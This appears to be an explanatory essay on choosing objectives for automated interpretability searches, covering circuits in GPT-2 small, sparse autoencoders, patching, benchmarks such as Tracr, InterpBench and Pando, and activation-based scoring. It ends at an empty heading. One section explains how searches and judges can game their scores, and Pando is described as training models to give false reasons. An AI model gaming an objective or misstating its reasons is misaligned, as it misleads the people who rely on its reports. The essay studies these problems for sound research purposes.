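# What Objective Should an Automated Interpretability Search Optimize?

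## How an automated interpretability search works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Engineers design how the network is trained, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. For years they did this by hand, looking at the network's internal activity, guessing what some part of it was doing, testing the guess with an experiment, and starting again when the guess failed.

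Automated interpretability uses software to do some or all of that work. The software, often built on a language model, generates many possible explanations, scores each one and keeps the best. Its objective is the score it is designed to maximize. Because people check few of the candidates, the objective largely determines which explanations the search returns, and any flaw in it carries over into the results.

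### A running example: indirect object identification

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and proposed an account of how the model performs it. A simple way to do the task is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

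The task is easy to score because the right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word). The sentences come from templates, so an experimenter can make controlled swaps of names, places and objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives both as reasons for choosing the task. Before a language model picks its next token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", called the logit difference, is a finer measure than right or wrong. If it is positive, the model rates "Mary" as more probable, and its size shows by how much.

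### Components, features and circuits

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to a shared running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Components are the parts that an experimenter can examine or remove, which include heads, MLP layers, single neurons and the connections between them. Some heads late in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads.

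Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this property as polysemanticity. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, summarized in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which says that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. A feature is a direction meant to stand for one concept. In the example, a useful feature would be "this name has already appeared", active at the second "John" and inactive at "Mary".

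The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimizes

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of *z* has its own direction in the decoder, and these directions are the candidate features. They are unlabeled, so a person or a program has to work out what each one stands for.

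A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone proposes as the part that performs a task. Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the Mary sentence that contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Its main groups of heads follow the procedure above. Duplicate token heads signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. People found this circuit by experiment, so it may contain mistakes.

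### The search loop

In symbols, a search returns

*e*\* = arg max *S*(*e*), over all *e* in *E*

where *E* is the set of explanations the search can produce and *S* is the objective. Systems differ in what they start from and in how they move through *E*. The agent that Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built, a language model that plans its own experiments, receives a task, 20 prompts and a list of components already known to take part. It returns groups of components with a sentence or two on what each group does.

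*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes the loop for a single feature. Suppose the feature is active at the second "John". A language model agent looks at the texts that activate the feature most and writes competing hypotheses, such as "personal names" and "a name that has already appeared in the sentence". For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs them all through the model under study and records the activations. "Personal names" scores badly because it wrongly predicts activity at "Mary" and at the first "John". The agent ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, checks which measures were weakest, revises the hypotheses and tests again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the leading hypothesis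 stops changing and it finds no new counterexamples. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both.

The same loop can search for a circuit, where each candidate is a subset of the model's connections. One well-known algorithm, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It disables one connection, measures how much the output changes, deletes the connection if the change is below a threshold, and goes on to the next. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

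Some searches use a pass mark instead of a ranking. In Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, the agent writes down before each experiment which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. If the hypothesis is refuted, it is added to the agent's instructions as ruled out, and the agent proposes another. Pass or fail still serves as an objective, because the search continues until an attempt passes or the budget runs out.

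### Locations and descriptions

ACDC produces a list of the components and connections that matter for a task, without describing them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent produces a text description of what a component or feature responds to or does. Khan and colleagues treat locating and describing as separate jobs, and their agent begins only after another method has supplied the location.

Different scores apply to locations and descriptions. Faithfulness tests a location by measuring how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. A set of heads gets the same faithfulness score however anyone describes it. An activation score tests a description by measuring how well it predicts a feature's activity. The description can score well even if the feature has no influence on the output.

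A search can find the right component but describe it wrongly. Suppose it correctly picks out a name mover head, but the answer in every test prompt happens to be the first name mentioned. The descriptions "copies the first name in the sentence" and "copies the name that occurs only once" then fit the data equally well. A prompt with the names reversed, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", would distinguish them. Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability as a cycle of dividing a network into parts, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. When validation fails, the fault may lie in the description or in how the network was divided.

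### Ablation and activation patching

Experimenters test whether a component matters by replacing its signal and observing how the output changes. This is called ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the signal.

In a toy model, the logit difference is the sum of what one head adds and what everything else adds. On the original sentence, the head adds 3 and the rest adds 1, for a total of 4. The head adds 1 on a variant in which Alice gives the drink, and −1 on a variant in which Mary gives it and the right answer is "John". Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a set of prompts, here (3 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1. Resampling replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, here the one in which Mary gives the drink.

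| Treatment of the head | Head adds | Rest adds | Logit difference | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 3 | 1 | 4 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Resampling | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The causal effect is the change in the model's output, and the same head has an effect of 3, 2 or 4 depending on the replacement. Across the three prompts, this head shifts the output towards "Mary" by 1 on average. Mean ablation keeps that constant shift and removes only the 2 points that depend on the sentence, while zero ablation removes both.

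Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a built-in offset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zeros can push a model far from its normal activity. Mean ablation and resampling stay closer to it and delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Every indirect object sentence repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

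Experimenters usually resample from many prompts and average the effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and then measures one effect. In the toy model, resampling from the three prompts gives effects of 0, 2 and 4, which average to 2, the same effect that mean ablation gives. The two methods agree because the toy model only adds. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the results can differ.

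Resampling is one form of activation patching, in which an experimenter saves a component's activation from one run and writes it into another. The table shows noising, which puts a value from an altered prompt into the original run and may break the behaviour. Denoising puts a value from the original run into the altered one and may restore the behaviour. Suppose that when Mary gives the drink, the rest of the model adds −1, so the logit difference is −2. Writing in the head's output from the original sentence raises the difference to 3 − 1 = 2, which restores 4 of the 6 points between −2 and 4.

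Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising and denoising can give different results in a real model. If the behaviour requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising one fully restores the behaviour.

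### How a score can rise without a better explanation

Gaming an objective means raising the score without improving the explanation. It doesn't require intent, because optimization alone can do it. If a search scores 1,000 equally good descriptions, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high on average. With 10 descriptions, it would be about 1.5 points too high, so the larger search gets a higher score without finding a better description.

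Real objectives also have systematic weaknesses, and a search that learns from its earlier scores can come to exploit them. Barez and colleagues warn that if automated interpretability helps improve the models that do the interpreting, the resulting feedback loop may saturate the metrics without improving understanding. A search can exploit its objective in four main ways.

Test items can contain cues that give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines tests in which code chooses snippets of text, decides where to crop them and marks certain tokens. Any of these choices may differ between snippets where the feature is active and those where it is not. If the active ones have fewer marks, a scorer can answer correctly by counting marks, regardless of the description. Elsewhere in machine learning, this problem is called shortcut learning. A search that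 tries more descriptions, or more ways of prompting the scorer, is more likely to find a combination that leads the scorer to follow the cue.

Testing a circuit can change how the model computes its answer. Wang and colleagues describe backup name mover heads, which take over the copying when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones. A proposed circuit that omits the regular heads but includes the backups may therefore produce "Mary", even though the intact model produces it by another path. A patch can also improve the score just by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model favours the wrong name on an altered prompt, so a patch that only destroys this preference will improve the logit difference. In the toy model, a move from −2 to 0 would count as 2 points restored. Testing each candidate circuit damages the network in a different way, and GPT-2 small's 144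 heads allow more than 10⁴³ subsets. The more of them a search tries, the more likely it is to find one whose damage happens to push the output in the right direction.

Some hypotheses are flexible enough to fit anything. A search can add a clause to a description for each example that doesn't fit ("repeated names, or drinks, or the word after a comma") until the description covers every case in the test and predicts nothing outside it. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, if it grows without limit, ends up with one feature per data point, which amounts to a copy of the data. Longer searches and larger dictionaries leave more room for this kind of overfitting. Fresh test examples expose some of it, but only until the search begins to use the results on those examples too.

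Finally, many objectives rely on a judge, a language model that grades the explanation, sometimes by comparing it with one that human experts have published. Haklay and colleagues distinguish two ways this comparison can mislead: memorization and informed guessing. A language model trained on the indirect object paper can produce the phrase "name mover head" without running an experiment, and a judge trained on the same paper may recognize the phrase. Guessing doesn't even require having seen the paper, because anyone who knows that the task is to produce the right name can suppose that some late head copies it. Each round of revising the explanation to improve its grade favours wording that the judge rates as plausible, whether or not the experiments support it.

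## Models whose circuits are already known

Researchers can test an objective on a model whose circuit for a task is already known. They run a search with that objective and check whether each component it returns belongs to the known circuit. They can also use the objective to score the known circuit and see whether a wrong circuit scores higher.

The value of testing a search against a reference answer depends on where that answer comes from. A known circuit is one that the builders of a test model fixed in advance. It is almost certainly correct, but the model is usually tiny and artificial. Some builders instead plant a rule, which determines what the model does but not which components do it. A published circuit, such as the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, comes from a model that nobody built for testing, but the researchers who found it may have made mistakes.

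### Tracr: compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network GPT-2 is) without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's components can do. Some operations work on each position in the text separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

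One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

| Line | Value on the input x, a, c, x | Component |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP in layer 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Head in layer 2 (where it attends) |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Head in layer 2 (what it copies) |

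The compiler builds a graph of these operations and lists the values each can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or a head, and assigns these components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the model's running total and writes out the weights. Here the running total has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for the answer. At the last position, the head averages the values 1, 0, 0 and 1, and writes 1/2.

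Every layer must have both a head and an MLP, so the finished model also contains a head in layer 1 and an MLP in layer 2 that do nothing. A search makes an error if it returns either of these or misses the first MLP. The program also supplies the right description of each working component, such as "marks every x" for the first MLP.

Compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so a method could succeed just by reading the dimensions one at a time. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe success on compiled models as a minimum bar. They add that a method could fail on compiled models and still be useful, because it might rely on some property that only trained models have.

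Training a projection that squeezes the running total into fewer dimensions was meant to make the models more realistic. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs differed from the original model's. Their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The compressed model seems to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the program gives every possible position its own slot. The program was therefore no longer an exact answer key for how the model computed its outputs.

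### InterpBench: training that preserves the circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) get realistic weights by training a new network while constraining it to implement the known circuit. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. They first assign each component of the program's circuit to a component of the new network. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no role in the circuit.

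Their method, strict interchange intervention training, uses activation patching as a training signal. Take the fraction program, with x, a, c, x as the main input and c, c, c, x as a second one. Training penalizes three kinds of error:

- **Wrong response to a swap inside the circuit.** Training copies the first MLP's output from the second input into the run on the main one. In the program, this changes `is_x` to 0, 0, 0, 1 and the answer to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The network must give the same answer.
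- **Any response to a swap outside the circuit.** Training does the same with a head that has no assigned part. The answer must remain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- **Wrong behaviour with no swap.** The network must simply get the task right.

An older version of the method lacked the second penalty. Gupta and colleagues found that this version let components outside the circuit contribute to the computation, even when the assigned components responded correctly to every swap. With the penalty, they trained each network until it passed both swap tests on all the validation data. The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than those of compiled ones.

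Even so, the circuits are certain only under the kind of intervention used in training. Resampling or mean-ablating a component outside the circuit has almost no effect, but zero-ablating it sometimes has a large effect. In one model, zeroing the median outside component changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues say that either the circuits may not be entirely correct or zero ablation may be unreliable.

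Ablating all the components outside the circuit together also lowered accuracy in some models, especially those that output a number. In one of these, only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of their original value, and 84.1% within 0.25. An objective based on ablating everything outside a candidate circuit can therefore score the correct circuit poorly.

Gupta and colleagues score a search by having it rank all the connections, then computing the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. They argue that a method that fails on models this simple will not find accurate circuits in large language models. That seems right for most methods, but they also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. A search that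 relies on gradients might fail for that reason alone. Passing shows that a search can recover one small algorithm from realistic weights, but not that it can handle a model that runs many tasks through the same components, as large language models do.

### MIB: ordinary models on a common set of tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built mainly around ordinary trained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Two of its four tasks are well studied: indirect object identification, and addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The other two are multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and school science questions. Each prompt is paired with a fixed altered version for activation patching, so all methods are tested on the same swaps. A private test set makes it harder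 to tune a method to the questions. For indirect object identification, that set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

In the circuit localization track, a method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on, up to all of them. It scores these circuits by two versions of faithfulness. Nobody knows the right circuit in the four ordinary models, so this track can check individual connections only in a fifth model, which the team trained, following InterpBench, to do indirect object identification. A high score on Llama therefore shows that a search is good at finding faithful circuits, but not that faithfulness is the right objective.

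The causal variable localization track tests claims that a particular feature carries a particular quantity. Suppose someone claims to have found the feature that holds the carried 1 in an addition. The test runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and copies in the feature's value from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps on which the model gives the predicted answer. (Indirect object identification uses a score based on logits, and this track adds a fifth task about the attributes of cities.)

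The methods that Mueller and colleagues tried did poorly at locating the carry variable in addition, performing at chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect. People carry digits when they add on paper, but it is only a hypothesis that language models do the same. A search may therefore fail to find a hypothesized variable because the hypothesis is wrong.

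### FIND: describing a planted function

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can describe what a function does, but not whether it can locate the function in a network. It contains more than 2,000 functions that imitate what parts of a network might compute. About half take numbers and most of the rest take strings of letters. The others give a high value to words related to some concept, as a neuron might, or map countries to their capitals except in one region. The agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description, sometimes with code.

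The best agent in 2023, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the reasons for failure still matter. Agents tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. On functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 scored 56% when it chose all the inputs itself and 89% when it began with a list that included two relevant words. An objective can't reward the right description if the search never tries the inputs that would suggest it.

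*FIND* also shows how much the scoring method matters, even when the correct answer is known. For string functions, Schwettmann and colleagues ran the agent's code and compared its output with the function's. They also gave the agent's verbal description to a language model, which had to pick the function's real behaviour out of three examples. GPT-4 scored 23% on the first test and 82% on the second, where guessing would score 33%. On the second test, a vague description can be enough to rule out the two unrelated examples.

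Passing the test shows that an agent can work out a function from its inputs and outputs. The functions are separate programs that the agent can't look inside, so the test doesn't measure whether the agent could find the responsible components in a large model.

### Pando: rules trained into a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained rules into 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B and tested whether looking inside the models helped an agent recover the rules. Each copy makes yes-or-no decisions based on ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its brand, price and mileage. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Some copies learned to state their true reason after each decision, some learned to state a false reason that cites only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

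This variation matters because a tool can look useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Let *D* be the examples that the agent sees, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that for the best possible predictor

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision once the rest is known. If the model has already stated its rule, little remains to add.

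Every agent saw ten decisions. One language model proposed a rule, and another applied it to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of cases predicted correctly, each with a margin of error of about two points.

| Agent receives | No reason trained | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
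| Also gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking for the reason worked best when the reason was true. Otherwise, only the gradient-based tools helped, by about three to five points. These tools, which include a refined version called relevance patching, estimate how much each field pushes the decision towards yes or no. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were the final ones, and circuit tracing builds a graph of the features that contribute to an output.

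The gradient-based tools were better at finding the relevant fields than these accuracies suggest. In the copies with no trained reason, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields (F1, which penalizes both omissions and false alarms) from 61.6 to 78.4. The agents still had trouble finding the exact thresholds. The logit lens, one of the tools that didn't help, gave scores that depended mostly on which field it was reading and hardly at all on whether the rule used that field.

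A simple program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well as the best tool. It took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples and scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions. It had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model couldn't assume.

Zhong and colleagues also used accuracy on these models as an objective. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the interpretability agent, using only the car-buying models with no trained reason. Accuracy on those models rose from 80.7% with relevance patching to 82.7%. Some of the gain carried over to other kinds of decision, where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.6%, though most of these differences are within the margins of error. The search found no new source of information inside the model.

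The fields in Pando appear by name in the prompt, and the rules are short, so failure here is a bad sign for harder audits. Success would be less informative, because an agent could recover the whole rule without learning which components carry it out. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store decision trees internally.

### Published circuits

GPT-2 small learned indirect object identification from ordinary text, along with its other abilities. A search that recovers the published circuit has therefore handled shared components and backup heads, which most constructed models lack. But when the search and the published circuit disagree, either could be wrong, and a search that finds a real component the researchers missed will score lower for it.

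Gupta and colleagues checked the indirect object circuit by resampling each component over 10,000 prompts. Some components outside the circuit affected the model's answer more than some inside it. Replacing the output of the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied that MLP, and the version of the circuit that others use as an answer key omits it. The large effect doesn't prove that the MLP belongs in the circuit, since the MLP may do general processing that every task needs. But a search scored against this answer key is marked wrong for including the MLP, even though no one has settled whether it belongs.

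Other published accounts have needed correction. Lindner and colleagues cite the account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Later tests showed that this account needed revision to explain the performance of even small attention-only models.

Memorization is another drawback of published circuits, as Haklay and colleagues warn. For this reason, Khan and colleagues left indirect object identification out of their test set, which they built from 84 of the InterpBench models.

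## Scoring a description by whether it predicts activations

An accurate description of a feature should let a reader predict where the feature will be active in new text. To compute an activation score, a language model called the scorer reads the description and some text and predicts the feature's activations. The score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

Nobody has to know the right description in advance, because predictions are checked against the model's real activations, and running the model on more text produces more of them. If the text is new, a description that merely lists the examples it came from will score badly. The test is also cheap enough to run on every feature of a large sparse autoencoder. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that scoring 100,000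 features with an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, can cost less than $700, while a person who spent five minutes on each feature would need about four working years.

### Simulation

The method began at OpenAI with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read texts in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description, it went through a set of texts and guessed how active the neuron would be at each token. This second step is called simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

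*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Here *ā* and *s̄* are averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A hypothetical feature responds mainly to repeated names, and its description is "a name that has already appeared". Given the six tokens "John met Mary and John smiled", the scorer therefore predicts an activation of 6 at the second "John" and 0 elsewhere. These predictions average 1, while the real activations average 2.

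| Token | *a* | *s* | *a* − 2 | *s* − 1 | Product | (*a* − 2)² | (*s* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| met | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| John | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 36 | 25 |
| smiled | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 50 | 30 |

The score is 36 / √(50 × 30), or about 0.93. The description "personal names" would make the scorer predict 6 at all three names, which gives 18 / √(50 × 54), or about 0.35, so a search would keep the first description. Halving every prediction would change neither score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

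Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI reported that most scored poorly and just over 1,000 reached 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description may capture only a correlation and fail on other kinds of text. If a neuron is active on full stops, the description "full stops" predicts its activations equally well whether the neuron is preparing the model to capitalize the next word or counting sentences.

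Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few texts per feature and favour texts in which the feature is active. This inflates the scores of broad descriptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of Paulo and colleagues' work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every active case but also many inactive ones, and its score drops only slightly if the test contains few of those. The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, so it produces no false positives but misses every "won't stop".

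### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that its description should above all separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. They test this with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five short texts, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

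The usual measure for such answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active cases judged active + share of inactive cases judged inactive)

Most features are active in less than 0.1% of texts, so a scorer that always predicted "inactive" would have an ordinary accuracy above 99.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues test each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so the two measures are equal.

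Balanced accuracy can make a description look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and the scorer correctly classifies 95% of active texts and 95% of inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 95%. Among 100,000 texts, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flags 4,995 of the rest, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct.

The score also depends on which inactive texts are used. Suppose a scorer given the description "the word stop" recognizes 95 of 100 active texts. If 100 inactive texts are drawn at random, perhaps one contains "stop", and the balanced accuracy is 97%. If 40 of them contain "stop" in other phrases, it falls to 77.5%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. They suggest drawing harder cases from similar features,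 which is the idea behind contrastive scores.

The choice of active texts also affects the score. For one feature, a description written from the strongest examples was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Another, written from examples at every strength, added words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The broader description scored 93% on detection and the narrower one 74%, because the test included weak activations. A test that used only the strongest activations would not have revealed the narrower description's failures on weaker ones. For a feature related to food, the strongest examples produced a clear description that scored 89%, while the full range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%.

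Activation scores for a single description can also differ by method. One feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it named the right kind of word but not the right kind of text. A description about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognize that the marked text was a link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the link were active. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

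### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well a description fitted a text, on a four-point scale from "not related" to "describes the activation". The sample had 81 descriptions and 700 texts, and each description's rating was an average over at least five texts. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same items. The costs are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

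| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |

Simulation is available at the lower price only if the scorer's provider reveals the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which companies with closed models often don't. Two other scores agreed with people much less. One measures whether the description makes the text easier for a language model to predict (0.34), and the other compares numerical representations of the description and the text (0.32).

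On this evidence, fuzzing offers a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than simulation, though its lead in accuracy is uncertain. With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.72. The raters and the scorers both judged descriptions against text. Their agreement suggests that a language model can stand in for a person on this task, but both could still give high marks to a description that misleads people about what the feature does.

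### Training a model on the score

A search can go further than picking the best of the descriptions that an ordinary language model writes. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to write descriptions that score well. The model takes a feature's direction as input. It first learned to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Then it wrote six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand new features. Another language model wrote four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score was the highest activation that any of its texts produced:

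*s*(*e*) = max *a*(*t*), over the texts *t* written from description *e*

For each feature, He and colleagues paired the highest-scoring candidate, as the preferred answer, with one that scored clearly lower, as the rejected answer. They used these pairs for direct preference optimization, a training method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They then repeated the process with candidates from the improved model.

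They tested the result on 300 unseen features in each of six layers. For generative accuracy, which is close to the training reward, a language model writes ten new sentences from the description, and the score is the share of them that push the feature above half its recorded maximum. Training did not use the output score. To compute it, the experimenters amplify the feature while the model writes, and a judge uses the description to pick out the resulting text from two other sets, made by amplifying random features. Guessing would score 33%. In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among four other sources of descriptions, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

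| Model and layer | Generative accuracy, best rival | Generative accuracy, SAEExplainer | Output score, best rival | Output score, SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 49.4 | 54.5 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 25 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 10 | 44.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 67.7 |
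| Gemma-2 27B, layer 22 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

SAEExplainer scored 10 to 27 points higher on generative accuracy than Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which it had learned to imitate. It was not trained on the output score, and its gain there was smaller, at 4 to 15 points. SAEExplainer had the best output score on five of the six layers. He and colleagues tested this lead for statistical significance only at layer 15 of Llama, where the 6-point advantage over GPT-5's descriptions fell just short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.058).

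A further experiment suggests that optimizing harder for the activation score can make descriptions worse in other ways. He and colleagues varied the number of candidates per feature from 2 to 6 to 10 on one layer of Gemma-2 9B. Generative accuracy rose with each increase, while the output score fell. They attribute this to larger pools favouring descriptions that name a strong trigger but omit part of the feature's broader meaning. This is plausible because the reward depends only on the most activating of four texts and doesn't penalize a description for missing the feature's other uses.

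One description named the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file and several programming terms. A text written from it activated the feature at 136, while the highest activation on record was 81. He and colleagues count this as a success. The description certainly contains effective triggers, but an activation far above any on record is weak evidence of what ordinary text activates the feature. Their human test is more reassuring on this point. Three annotators used the descriptions to choose between a text that strongly activated a feature and a similar one that didn't. On average, they chose correctly 43.7 times out of 50 with SAEExplainer's descriptions and 40.7 times with Claude's.

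### Rebuilding the activation

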